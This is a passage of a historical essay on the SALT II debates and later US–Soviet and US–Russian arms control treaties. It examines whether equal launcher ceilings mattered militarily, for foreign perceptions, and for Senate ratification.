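At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more Backfire bombers outside the ceiling before the end of 1985, while scrapping 254 launchers that counted under it. Excluding the Backfire favoured Moscow, but the size of the advantage depends on whether one thinks a one-way flight to America was a serious plan.

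In return, the United States kept the right to build a similar bomber. Carter had told Gromyko in September 1978 that he was reserving that right. Two months earlier, Jones had publicly rejected building an American Backfire, yet in 1979 he listed the right to do so among the treaty's benefits. Officials valued an equal right they did not expect to use, as with the launchers Schlesinger wanted in 1974.

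### Cruise missiles on ships and on land

Bombers that carried cruise missiles counted towards the ceiling of 1,320, but their cruise missiles were not counted individually. A protocol due to last until the end of 1981 barred both countries from deploying cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres on ships, submarines or ground launchers, but let them continue testing such missiles.

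The ban's terms were identical for both sides, but the main programmes they affected were American. The ban would have barely restricted the United States, because its missiles would not have been ready before the protocol expired. Christman still thought the treatment unequal, because the United States was developing these missiles partly in response to the SS-20 and the Backfire, which the treaty hardly limited, and because Moscow might cite the temporary ban as a precedent for a permanent one.

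He thought the timetable offered some protection. The Soviets had to finish their cuts to 2,250 by the day the protocol ended, so they could not withhold the cuts to get an extension.

### The charge that equality was a façade

At the same hearing in July 1979, Jackson told Brown that the treaty did not satisfy his 1972 amendment. He said the Senate had wanted equality that took account of throw-weight, and that a team of giants and a team of dwarfs could have the same number of players without being equal. Brown replied that if the dwarfs were just as strong and agile, the situation was not unequal.

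Jackson's argument about throw-weight had little support in the wording of the amendment, which did not mention it, and every numerical ceiling in SALT II was the same for both countries. He had a better case on heavy missiles, because the treaty allowed the Soviet Union to have them but not the United States.

Brown defended the treaty by arguing that it gave each side some advantages and that these balanced. The negotiators had set aside the heavy missiles, the Backfire and the American weapons in Europe in a series of compromises, and it was unfair to complain about two of these and ignore the third. Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, gave a practical version of the argument in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979). He warned that if senators amended the treaty to win one point, they would at best reopen others already resolved in America's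 favour.

Nobody showed that the exclusions balanced, because the two governments had never agreed on what a heavy missile or an F-111 in Britain was worth. *SALT Two* (Sloss 1978) compares the Backfire with the forward-based systems and notes that some people thought the United States had given up more. That seems wrong if we count only weapons that could hit the other superpower, because the American aircraft were more numerous and closer to their targets, and Moscow also faced the British and French forces. If we include threats to allies, the Soviet position looks much better, since the SS-20 and the Backfire could both reach western Europe. The claim that the exclusions balanced meant only that both governments could accept them.

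But "façade" is too strong a word for a treaty that would have required the Soviet Union to give up a tenth of its launchers and limited the SS-18 to ten warheads. Christman worried about what would happen later. The 300 heavy missiles were 13 percent of a force of 2,250, but they would be 27 percent if a future treaty halved the total and the Soviets kept them all. Both countries could tolerate large exceptions at 1979 levels because they had so many other weapons.

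### Building up to the ceiling

Another objection was that high equal ceilings would increase the number of weapons. Sloss, a State Department official writing soon after Vladivostok, reported the argument that a limit of 2,400 would require the United States to build up in order to be equal. He estimated that the United States could add about 250 launchers, while the Soviet Union would have to remove about 150.

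The build-up in launchers did not happen. In June 1979 the United States had 1,710 missile launchers, the same number as in 1967. Its bomber force had been shrinking, as Sloss noted. The final treaty also lowered the ceiling to 2,250, below the total that either country declared.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union built up almost to the unequal limit set by the 1972 Interim Agreement, which allowed it 2,358 missile launchers. It had about 2,050 at the end of 1972 and 2,348 in June 1979, including the full 950 allowed on submarines. Many of the additional launchers were already under construction in 1972, so the agreement can hardly have caused the whole increase, but it did not prevent it either. Whether a country filled its allowance seems to have depended much more on what it was already building than on whether the other side's allowance was the same.

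The charge is stronger for MIRVs. Sloss thought the limit of 1,320 was designed to fit American plans. The Soviets would have needed to deploy about 120 MIRVed missiles a year to reach it by the end of 1985, and they had deployed 250 to 300 missiles a year at the peak of earlier programmes. He concluded that the limit held them below what they could build but still left them a very large programme. Doty observed that neither country would feel the limits until it reached them. In a Heritage Foundation collection of arguments, Nitze said that SALT II "limits the wrong things" and set the limits too high.

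Equality also gave American officials a reason to spend. Firmage and Henry warned in 1975 that an equal launcher ceiling, combined with larger Soviet missiles, would force the United States either to build bigger missiles of its own or to persuade Moscow to join in phasing out land-based missiles. They preferred the phase-out. By 1979 Carter had chosen to build the MX, a new ICBM with ten warheads. Jones called the decision an important step towards keeping parity within the treaty's limits, and said that if the nation accepted the treaty, it had to understand that a series of such programmes would be needed. He feared that otherwise the agreement would act as a tranquilliser on the public.

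This does not prove that the treaty caused the spending. An administration speaker said in 1979 that without SALT the United States would still need all the planned increases and many more (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). Leslie Gelb of the State Department predicted that spending on strategic forces would rise by 20 to 40 percent with an agreement and by 50 to 60 percent without one. Both men were arguing for ratification, and nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. But the Soviet programmes that worried Jones had begun well before the treaty, and the United States would probably have responded to them anyway.

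The ceilings were high largely because Moscow would not accept lower ones. In March 1977 Carter proposed deep cuts in heavy missiles and land-based MIRVs, and the Soviets harshly rejected them. *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* reports that his officials reminded senators of this two years later. Jeremy Stone supported the treaty as "something for nothing", but complained in the Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Relations Committee Urged to Shrink SALT II* (1979) that arms control had again restricted weapons only after both countries had as many as they wanted. He proposed keeping the structure of SALT II and lowering its limits by a fixed percentage every year.

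## Did unequal numbers make a country look weaker?

Kissinger and Schlesinger both expected other people to see the country with fewer launchers as the weaker one, and that expectation helped decide the terms at Vladivostok. Officials could have tested it by studying what foreigners believed and how they behaved, but they did little to find out. The available evidence suggests that foreign commentators paid more attention to warheads and missile size than to launcher totals. It contains no clear case of a government moving closer to Moscow because the Soviet total was larger.

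### How appearances were supposed to matter

The argument was that people abroad could not judge a missile's accuracy or a submarine's readiness, so they would compare simple totals. They would infer from the totals which country was stronger and more likely to stand firm, and act on that belief. An ally might make concessions to Moscow because it trusted American protection less, or Soviet leaders might press harder in a crisis. The United States would lose influence even if its forces could still deter an attack.

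Schlesinger mainly feared that Soviet leaders would overrate their lead and discover the mistake too late. He accepted that the United States would have to design its weapons partly around what other people believed, correctly or not. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books (1989), he argued that the country had to take "appropriate steps (by their lights)" to influence those people's beliefs.

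Nitze gave more weight to what third countries would do. If the nuclear balance changed significantly, he wrote, they would probably accommodate Soviet views more, and some would have a stronger reason to get their own nuclear weapons. He also expected Soviet leaders to exploit any change in their favour. They had sacrificed a great deal to pay for their missiles, which he took as evidence that they thought nuclear strength mattered politically.

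Nitze was warning about the future, however. He thought nobody disputed that rough parity had existed in 1969 and 1972 and still existed in 1974, and he called any net shift between those dates marginal. By his own account, the unequal totals of 1972 had not yet made the United States inferior.

Edward Luttwak, an American strategist, made the argument more generally in an essay for Donald Daniel's 1978 collection, *International Perceptions of the Superpower Military Balance*. He distinguished force, which is what weapons can physically do, from power, which is the ability to get other people to comply. Power depends on what those people believe about the weapons. On this view, an improvement that nobody abroad notices adds to a country's force but hardly to its power, while a visible missile could add to its power even if it were militarily useless.

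### What the press in four allied countries noticed

The Defense Department asked the CIA for evidence soon after Vladivostok. For the CIA's *Perceptions of the US-Soviet Strategic Balance* (1975), analysts at the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media, went through the main newspapers, magazines and radio broadcasts of West Germany, Britain, France and Japan from September 1974 to February 1975.

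Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings about halfway through the period, so the results help show whether foreigners judged strength by launcher totals. If they did, the news should have reassured them, but it reassured few of the commentators whom the analysts quoted.

The most persistent worry in West Germany was throw-weight, which the agreement did not limit. A technology writer for *Die Welt* said this omission had put the United States "at a disadvantage". A colleague cited American calculations that by 1980 the Soviet Union could have 15,000 to 17,000 separately aimed warheads to America's 10,000. Before the ceilings became public, *The Times* of London had warned that the Soviets might end up with 7,000 large warheads on land-based missiles to the Americans' 2,000.

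The French political writer Raymond Aron complained about equality itself. He wrote that Kissinger had hoped to agree with Moscow on a way to calculate equivalence, but that the agreement had "abandoned equivalence and gone back to equality". He expected the agreement to speed up the arms race. Another French commentator, Michel Tatu, viewed it more favorably and called the Soviet acceptance of equal ceilings an important concession.

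Japanese newspapers mostly complained that the ceilings were too high. Two also took the summit, as Ford would have wished, as a sign that both governments considered a nuclear balance essential to détente. Only one Japanese commentator clearly thought the Soviets had gained much more from the deal than the Americans. He compared Ford, whom he considered utterly inexperienced in diplomacy, to the ailing Roosevelt at Yalta.

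The German and British writers looked beyond the equal totals and asked how many warheads the missiles could carry, which is evidence against the idea that foreigners simply counted launchers. But their reactions support a broader version of Schlesinger's claim. A writer in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* said that confidence in the American deterrent would suffer if Washington had no credible answer to the new Soviet missiles.

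Another German, Dieter Cycon of *Die Welt*, did not think that aiming American missiles at Soviet missile bases would make the American guarantee of West Germany more believable. He wrote that the United States would find the risk too high as long as its own survival was not at stake. No ceiling could have removed this doubt, because he would have had the same reason for it if the Americans had been 500 launchers ahead.

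The survey contains even less support for the claim that allies would drift towards Moscow, since the officials who worried most about Soviet strength wanted to resist it. In December 1974 the West German chancellor, foreign minister and defence minister all called for a strong Western defence and warned NATO against letting its spending fall. In February a British defence minister said the alliance had to be able to deter "political blackmail" as well as attack.

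The survey is limited evidence because it covered only six months and four allies. It included no neutral or poor countries, where governments might have judged the balance more crudely. Official statements were rare and cautious, and a minister who had lost faith in American protection would have been very unlikely to say so on the radio. The CIA's reviewers also looked through classified diplomatic cables and found little to add, but the official who sent the report to the Pentagon admitted that there was "no agreed upon, systematic approach to perceptions".

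The analysts also did not compare reactions to equal and unequal totals. The best evidence that the 1972 gap bothered an ally is still the question Japan's defence minister asked Schlesinger about it, and the minister knew more about missiles than most people. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan, 2022) reports that archives and interviews from both superpowers show that even their leaders understood the balance in inconsistent and subjective ways.

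### Experts who worried about what other people thought

Many American experts were more certain about foreign opinion than this evidence allowed. Steven Kull, a psychotherapist who had turned to studying nuclear policy, interviewed 84 of them for his book *Minds at War*. He chose people reputed to be "pro-defense", including former secretaries of defence, former members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, members of Congress and think-tank analysts. He asked them why the United States needed to match particular Soviet weapons, and argued with their answers. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described the results in The New York Review of Books.

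Some of his subjects thought the reason was obvious, because the stronger side has the advantage in any fight. But many, perhaps most, accepted that numbers were not decisive at existing levels. They wanted to match the Soviets because allies, poor countries or nervous American voters believed the numbers mattered. A former member of the Joint Chiefs said he was not really concerned about the military side of the balance, but he still wanted the United States to keep up because governments in the third world "just count".

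One man told Kull that the United States should build weapons that made it look as if it thought it could win a nuclear war, although he agreed that the idea was senseless. Kull asked how he knew that the Soviets were not doing the same. The man gave a surprised laugh and said that he didn't know, and that if they were, "it sure is a waste of GNP on both sides".

The interviews are good evidence of how these experts reasoned, though Kull had picked them for their views and had strong views of his own, which Bundy shared. They are not evidence about the third world, because Kull was asking Americans. They also don't show that the experts were wrong, since an ally's mistaken belief that the United States is behind could still lead it to make real concessions to Moscow. The weakness in the experts' case was that they took the foreign belief for granted and assumed that only new weapons could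 change it.

### Did Washington create the impression it feared?

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who studied how governments misread each other, thought the perceptions argument could be self-fulfilling. Foreigners had no strong reason of their own to care whether one superpower had several hundred more missile launchers than the other. But if American leaders kept saying that such gaps were dangerous, foreigners would reasonably believe them and conclude that the United States felt weak. The leaders could then cite the foreign reaction as proof that they had been right.

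Bundy made the same charge against Kull's experts. He wrote that people who wanted money for new weapons regularly announced a perilous imbalance to get it, and that NATO leaders heard them.

The CIA's survey supports this, because much of the foreign alarm that looked independent had come from Washington. The *Die Welt* writer who forecast up to 17,000 Soviet warheads used American figures. *Der Spiegel* attributed the fear of a Soviet surprise attack to the American military and members of Congress, and another German weekly quoted "critical observers in Washington" on the risk of inferiority. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine* published its article about lost confidence in support of warnings by Ford and Schlesinger. In Tokyo, *Mainichi* cited an announcement by Schlesinger as evidence that the Soviets were moving faster than expected.

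A good reply to Jervis is that no president could have kept the subject quiet. Soviet officials were already telling foreign audiences about their lead in ICBMs, and Jackson would have attacked an unequal agreement whatever the administration said about it. An unequal treaty would also have made the gap official. Experts argued about how many warheads Soviet missiles carried, but anyone could read the unequal submarine ceilings in the 1972 protocol. This argument supports equal numbers in a treaty more strongly than it supports equal numbers of weapons.

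Bundy thought that reassuring words would have been enough, a solution he called "available all the time". In the early 1980s many American experts believed the Soviets would soon be able to destroy the Minuteman force, a danger they called the "window of vulnerability". The alarm faded, he wrote, after a commission appointed by President Reagan declared there was no such window and Reagan repeatedly announced that the United States had caught up.

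His example is less clear than he made it sound. Reagan was also spending heavily on new weapons, including the MX and a more powerful submarine missile, which may be partly why foreigners believed him. But the Soviet lead in land-based missiles remained, so the episode does suggest that a government can change how people see a gap without closing it, if it stops describing the gap as a disaster.

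### Did the country with more weapons win crises?

If visible superiority brings influence, it should help in a confrontation. Carnegie Endowment (2023) cites Paul Huth and Bruce Russett's early study of nuclear and non-nuclear crises between 1900 and 1980. They concluded that seeking nuclear superiority was unlikely to be the most effective way for the United States to protect its friends or itself in a crisis.

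Matthew Kroenig (2013), however, found in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that the country with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to win a crisis. He examined 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in crises between 1946 and 2001, counting each pair once from each side to get 52 observations. The result held after he allowed for conventional strength, the stakes and each country's ability to retaliate. He reasoned that the country with more weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it would run a greater risk of war before backing down.

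*Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) re-analysed Kroenig's data. The two observations from each confrontation are not independent, because if one country wins, the other does not. Kroenig had tried to correct for this by grouping them, but an error left him with 17 groups instead of 26. In his results, the probability of seeing such a strong association if superiority made no difference was 0.003. With the correct groups it was 0.039, and with an adjustment better suited to such a small sample it was 0.072, above Kroenig's threshold of 0.05.

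They also questioned several of his judgments about what had happened. For example, Kroenig had counted the Soviet Union as the winner of its 1969 border clashes with China, although Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island and the standard database recorded a stalemate. If each proposed revision had only about a 5 percent chance of being right, his result was no longer statistically significant, even at the looser threshold of 0.10.

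A harder problem was that in all but two observations, the side with more nuclear weapons also had stronger conventional forces, so the data could not really separate their effects. Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent association between winning and having nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, but they warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few crises. If that pattern holds, a gap in launchers would not have mattered much in the 1970s, when both superpowers could retaliate.

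Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied threats instead of whole crises. They asked how often a country got its way when it threatened force to make another country change the status quo. Their data for a later book covered 210 such threats from 1918 to 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. They concluded that nuclear weapons were "uniquely poor instruments of compellence".

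Kroenig objected that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data gave bizarre results, since neither conventional strength nor the stakes did much to predict who won a crisis. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, they replied that what countries signalled to each other during a crisis mattered much more. They considered this a reason to trust the data, because modern theories of bargaining predicted it.

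In a later study, *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin report that the side with the larger arsenal tended to win crises when the two arsenals were close in size, but had no advantage when they were very unequal. Their explanation is that a country with a tiny arsenal will usually give way early unless doing so would also threaten its existence, so the weak countries that do end up in crises are the ones with the most reason to hold out.

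Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that this problem affects all of the studies. If governments can see a crisis coming, those that expect to lose will avoid it, and those that remain will be well matched. The nuclear balance would then predict little about who wins, even if it had been decisive before the crisis began. Downes and Glaser expect the balance to matter more when a threat comes as a surprise and the target has had no chance to stay out.

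That does not rule out the influence Nitze had in mind, since an ally that quietly accommodated Moscow would not appear in a list of crises. But if superiority frightened opponents, they should start fewer confrontations. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, a statistical study, found that nuclear-armed countries were no less likely to start a crisis with an opponent whose arsenal was larger than their own.

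None of this work directly tests the case for equal launcher ceilings. As Logan points out, recent statistical studies measure superiority by counting warheads. By that measure the United States was ahead in 1972, even though it had fewer launchers. Even if Kroenig was right that states with larger arsenals win crises, that would not show that the American shortfall in launchers did harm. His result would fit Kissinger's preference for a lead in MIRVs at least as well as Schlesinger's preference for equal totals.

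### What equality was worth to Moscow

Schlesinger's version of the argument depended on Soviet leaders overrating what their missiles could do. Documents that became available after the Cold War make this less likely. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Pavel Podvig used a Soviet official's papers to compare the missiles' performance with American estimates. American intelligence believed that the improved models of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets, but Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, put the figure at 350 to 400 metres. Increasing the miss distance by 50 percent cuts a warhead's lethality against a silo by more than half. Podvig calculated that in 1991 the Soviet force was barely as capable of destroying silos as American intelligence had believed it was ten years earlier.

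Soviet leaders may still have valued their large force for the standing it gave them. In 1971 Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told a Communist Party congress that no important international question could now be decided without the Soviet Union or against it.

The Americans put some of this recognition in writing. On 29 May 1972, three days after the Interim Agreement, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a declaration called the Basic Principles of Relations. Besides renouncing unilateral advantage, it listed equality among the principles on which the two countries would build normal relations. It also said that peace between them required each to recognize the other's security interests "based on the principle of equality". The declaration contained no numbers and limited no weapons, but Moscow valued it because an American president had signed it.

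Soviet leaders therefore won recognition as equals in the same week that they won a higher limit on launchers. They saw no contradiction, because the extra launchers fitted their idea of equal security. They kept asking for a higher ceiling than the Americans' until Vladivostok, so it is hard to say how much they cared about equal totals for their own sake.

The Soviets were behind in MIRVs, and seem to have cared more about matching the Americans there. Aron, a French journalist, guessed that the limit of 1,320 was so high partly because the United States already had about 800 MIRVed missiles and the Russians wanted "an equality obvious to all". His guess fits Brezhnev's refusal that year to accept far fewer MIRVed missiles than the United States.

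Recognition also meant different things to the two governments. Many Americans hoped that a Soviet Union treated as an equal would behave with more restraint. Nitze quoted a summary of the Soviet position by Malcolm Mackintosh, a British specialist. Mackintosh thought Moscow wanted a special relationship with the United States and American acceptance of Soviet definitions of parity. He expected it to keep trying to change the political alignments of countries it considered important. In his paraphrase, Moscow would tell the Americans that they were "making a great mistake" if they expected détente to soften the ideological struggle. Three years after the Basic Principles, the Soviet Union was airlifting weapons to one side in Angola's civil war while the United States armed the other.

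## Did formal equality get treaties accepted?

SALT II contained the equal totals that Senator Jackson had asked for, but the Senate never voted on it. The Interim Agreement of 1972 had let the Soviet Union keep 648 more missile launchers than the United States, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. Judging by those two cases, equal numbers were neither necessary nor sufficient for Senate approval. But the Interim Agreement was meant to last only five years and needed a simple majority, while SALT II was a treaty and needed two-thirds. The Senate did approve four treaties with equal limits, signed between 1987 and 2010. Equal limits helped them pass, but so did a Soviet leadership that wanted to disarm.

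### Objections that equal ceilings did not answer

By 1979 both supporters and opponents of SALT II were appealing to essential equivalence. That spring, according to the Office of the Historian, an administration speaker said the treaty would help the United States maintain it. In July Edward Rowny, who had left the SALT delegation in protest, told senators that the United States would now "for the first time" be unable to maintain it. His testimony appears in the Heritage Foundation's collection of arguments. The two men agreed about what the ceilings were but disagreed about what the Soviets would build under them.

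Paul Nitze was by then a leading member of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group formed to warn the public about Soviet military power. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of a biography, he had found the Soviet build-up ambiguous: Moscow might overtake the United States and then stop at parity, or it might want superiority in launchers and throw-weight. Schlesinger had wanted the forces to look equal so that nobody would miscalculate, but by 1979 Nitze thought a treaty that only looked equal could make war more likely. Americans might believe they were stronger than the Soviet Union when they were weaker, and stumble into a war they would lose.

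Paul Warnke, formerly Carter's chief arms negotiator, told The New York Review of Books that the committee included thoughtful people, but said they focused on the throw-weight of Soviet land-based missiles and neglected the rest of the balance. In *Two Views on SALT*, where he and Nitze answered the same questions, Warnke warned that if the Senate rejected the treaty, the Soviets, who had negotiated with three presidents over almost ten years, would wonder what American foreign policy was. Nitze answered that one-sided arrangements would not improve relations.

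The same charge reached a much larger audience through *The SALT Syndrome*, a film by the American Security Council that television stations showed more than 500 times. In an extract, *The United States and SALT* (1979), the narrator says that the treaty "only appears to be equal". A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs says he worried about the imbalance in the 1972 agreement but supported it because Nixon was committed to new submarines, missiles and bombers. Another speaker complains that all of those programmes had since been cancelled, delayed or stretched out. On this account, the formally equal treaty was losing support because the new weapons that had won support for the unequal 1972 agreement had not arrived.

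Jackson also objected to the treaty for a reason that no numerical ceiling could have addressed. Henry Atkinson, in *Securing Peace*, argues that the senator opposed détente itself because he thought it would embolden the Soviets and help them gain a nuclear advantage.

Some senators who liked the treaty had doubts about whether the United States could check Soviet compliance. John Glenn of Ohio broadly supported it, but the Iranian revolution had deprived the CIA of the bases from which it monitored Soviet missile tests. He said he would vote no unless he was convinced that the United States could detect cheating, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. In an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Rowny complained that the American negotiators had also given way on the encryption of test data. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in October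 that the treaty would make Soviet forces easier to monitor, since without it Moscow could hide more. The administration welcomed this finding in the White House's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979). Glenn's concern was reasonable for any treaty, because equal limits are equal in practice only if both countries keep to them.

The simplicity of equal totals also helped opponents of SALT II. Ford had been able to defend Vladivostok in a sentence, but critics could attack the treaty just as briefly by saying that it didn't count the Backfire, a Soviet bomber able to reach the United States. Croker found that senators who wanted to explain a vote against the treaty chose the Backfire because voters could understand it, although it was far from the most important issue. The administration's best defence was that Moscow would never have agreed to count the bomber, but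 Croker gathered from Foreign Relations Committee staff that this argument was useless at home.

### Two committees

The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in November 1979 by 9 votes to 6, which was less than two-thirds. It added conditions, including one that required Moscow to accept Brezhnev's promises about the Backfire as legally binding. It rejected a proposal to count each Backfire as three-quarters of a launcher and each American FB-111 as half of one. That would have put an exchange rate into the treaty, and the committee expected the Soviets to refuse.

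The Armed Services Committee had no formal authority over treaties, but it held its own hearings from July to October. The printed testimony filled 1,610 pages, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of Activities During 1979* (1980). After closed meetings on 18, 19 and 20 December, ten members voted to issue a report against the treaty as it stood. The other seven voted "present" because they thought a report would intrude on the Foreign Relations Committee's work. Only seven of the committee's 17 members were Republicans, so at least three of the ten sat on the Democratic side.

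Rowny recalled that the report listed more than a dozen serious errors for the administration to correct. Croker quotes a draft that called the Soviet assurance about the Backfire "false", since Moscow had promised not to give the bomber a capability it already had. The drafters expected the Soviets to have nearly 400 Backfires when the treaty expired. They also opposed making the promise binding, because people would then think the problem was solved. A senator who wanted to fix the treaty therefore had opposite recommendations from two committees.

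### What Afghanistan changed

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan a few days after those meetings, and in January Carter asked the Senate to delay debate on the treaty. It is unclear whether the treaty would have passed without the invasion. Rowny put its support at about 55 votes and said it had been "dead in the water" for months. He was an opponent recalling the fight years later, so his count may be low. The historian Matthew Oyos thinks the outcome had become too close to call. The U.S. State Department's documentary history mentions a letter of serious concern signed by 19 senators. If all of them had voted no, opponents would have needed only 15 more votes to block the treaty.

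Signs of a compromise had appeared in the summer, when Kissinger testified that the next round of talks should remove the treaty's "inequities", above all the Soviet right to 308 heavy missiles. Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* lists his remedies: Moscow could give up the missiles, or the United States could gain the right to the same number or to more of some other weapon in return. Five years after Vladivostok, he still thought it acceptable to balance the forces by trading one weapon against another.

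This suggests that the treaty was short of a two-thirds majority in December, and that Carter would have needed to win votes with further conditions or more defence spending. After the invasion, he had no chance of winning them.

Other events had already hurt the treaty. Soviet leaders postponed the signing by three or four months to show their anger at Carter's recognition of China, which cost him time in the Senate. In September the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the debate. Carter's approval rating had fallen below 40 percent in 1978, and after a brief recovery his administration was in trouble again by mid-1979. These events had nothing to do with whether the ceilings were equal, but they made senators less willing to trust Moscow or take a risk for Carter.

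Equal limits did remove Jackson's main complaint of 1972, that the Soviet Union was allowed a higher total. To argue against the treaty, his allies now had to explain throw-weight or the range of a bomber.

### Keeping to limits without a treaty

Both governments kept to most of the limits anyway. The United States promised to do so as long as the Soviet Union complied, and Ronald Reagan renewed that promise, according to the Atomic Archive. In 1985 the Navy began dismantling the launch tubes of a Poseidon submarine so that a new Trident submarine would not put the country over the limit of 1,200 MIRVed missiles. The Soviet Union did not make the larger cut, down to 2,250 launchers, which the treaty would have required only if it had been in force.

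Reagan never treated this as a settlement. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report*, he insisted that "interim restraint" was no substitute for "deep and equitable reductions". His administration accused the Soviets of several violations, and in November 1986 it deliberately broke the limit of 1,320 by equipping one more B-52 for cruise missiles. By then the unratified limits had lasted over seven years, almost a year longer than the treaty was supposed to. The United States could easily observe them because they interfered so little with its plans, but the episode also shows that the limits had some value even though the Senate never voted on them.

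### What later treaties made equal

The table compares the agreements by what was equal, who had to cut more and how the Senate voted.

| Agreement | What was equal | Who had to cut more | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | No total; the Soviet limit was higher | Neither | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers | Soviet Union | None |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), 1987 | Zero missiles | Soviet Union | 93–5 |
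| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), 1990 | Tanks, artillery and other arms, by alliance | Soviet Union and its allies | 90–4 |
| START, 1991 | Launchers, warheads, throw-weight | Soviet Union, except in warheads | 93–6 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed launchers and warheads | United States | 71–26 |

In the INF Treaty, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both countries would have none, but the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the Americans were ahead. Chris McGuire, a former American arms control official who wrote the article, explains that Gorbachev had decided his country could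 not afford to continue the arms race. Gorbachev also gave up the old Soviet demand to count the British and French forces.

A limit of zero is easier to check than any other equal limit, because a single banned missile is a violation and inspectors don't have to count. Zero may also have made the concession easier for Gorbachev, since he signed the same promise as Reagan even though he had to destroy more than twice as many missiles.

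Favourable numbers still didn't satisfy everyone in Washington. In *INF Arms Control*, Representative Jack Kemp (1987) argued that the only test should be whether the treaty brought greater security to the West, and he feared for NATO without the American missiles. His objection resembles Nitze's in 1979. Both men judged a treaty by its effect on American security, so it hardly mattered to their argument which side scrapped more missiles.

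The CFE Treaty applied the same principle to armies. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Pact had far more tanks and guns, so it had to make most of the cuts. As with the INF Treaty, the equal limits left out an area of Western strength, which here was navies. Before the signing, the Soviet Union also moved large quantities of equipment east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply.

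This equality did not last. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and several of its members later joined NATO, so a balance between two alliances made little sense to Russia. Negotiators agreed in 1999 to replace the group limits with national ones, but the NATO countries would not ratify the new version while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

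START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, covered much more of what Jackson and Schlesinger had wanted to make equal. The Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* reports that Reagan opened the talks in 1982 by proposing a limit of 5,000 ballistic missile warheads for each country and large cuts in heavy missiles. The treaty that President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in 1991 allowed each country 1,600 launchers and 6,000 warheads, of which 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. It also limited each country's throw-weight to 3,600 metric tons.

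Those limits affected the two countries differently, according to their governments' figures for September 1990. The Soviet Union had 2,500 launchers and would lose 900, while the United States had 2,246 and would lose 646. The United States had slightly more warheads to remove, since it had 10,563 under the treaty's counting rules and the Soviet Union had 10,271. The throw-weight limit was the most lopsided. The Soviet Union had to cut its total of about 6,626 tons by 46 percent, while the United States had about 2,361 tons and didn't have to cut any.

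In October 1974 Kissinger put the chance that Moscow would accept equal throw-weight at close to zero. He was discussing a limit of 6 million pounds (about 2,700 metric tons), somewhat stricter than the one in START. Gorbachev later accepted the principle because his aims and his country's finances had changed, not because the formula had become less one-sided. START still left the two sides unequal in heavy missiles, halving the Soviet force from 308 to 154 and allowing the United States none.

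A treaty also had to be acceptable in Moscow, as START II showed. The treaty, which Bush and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on all land-based missiles. The Senate approved it 87 to 4. Many members of the Russian parliament objected that the equal ban applied to the core of Russia's force but not to American submarine missiles. Russia would also have had to build hundreds of single-warhead missiles to reach the permitted total, which it could not afford. Parliament delayed approval until 2000 and then attached conditions, and the treaty never took effect.

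New START, signed in 2010, is the one case in which the United States had to cut more than Russia. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed launchers. When it took effect in February 2011, Russia was already below both limits, with 1,537 warheads on 521 launchers, while the United States had 1,800 on 882. The Senate approved the treaty with only six votes to spare, after President Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. Critics worried about limits on missile defence and about Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty didn't cover.

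The political climate is a better explanation for whether the Senate approved equal limits than which country had to make the bigger cuts. The Soviet Union had to cut more under the INF, CFE and START treaties, which the Senate approved, but it would also have had to cut more under SALT II, which the Senate did not approve. Oyos notes that disagreements that had blocked arms control for years disappeared as the Cold War ended.

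### The end of New START

New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two countries negotiated a new framework, but Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that would include China.

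American officials did not complain that New START's limits were unequal. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department said that extending the treaty would not have been "beneficial for the United States", even if the law had allowed it, and pointed to China's build-up. Cook (2026) notes in *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump* that the treaty had never limited China.

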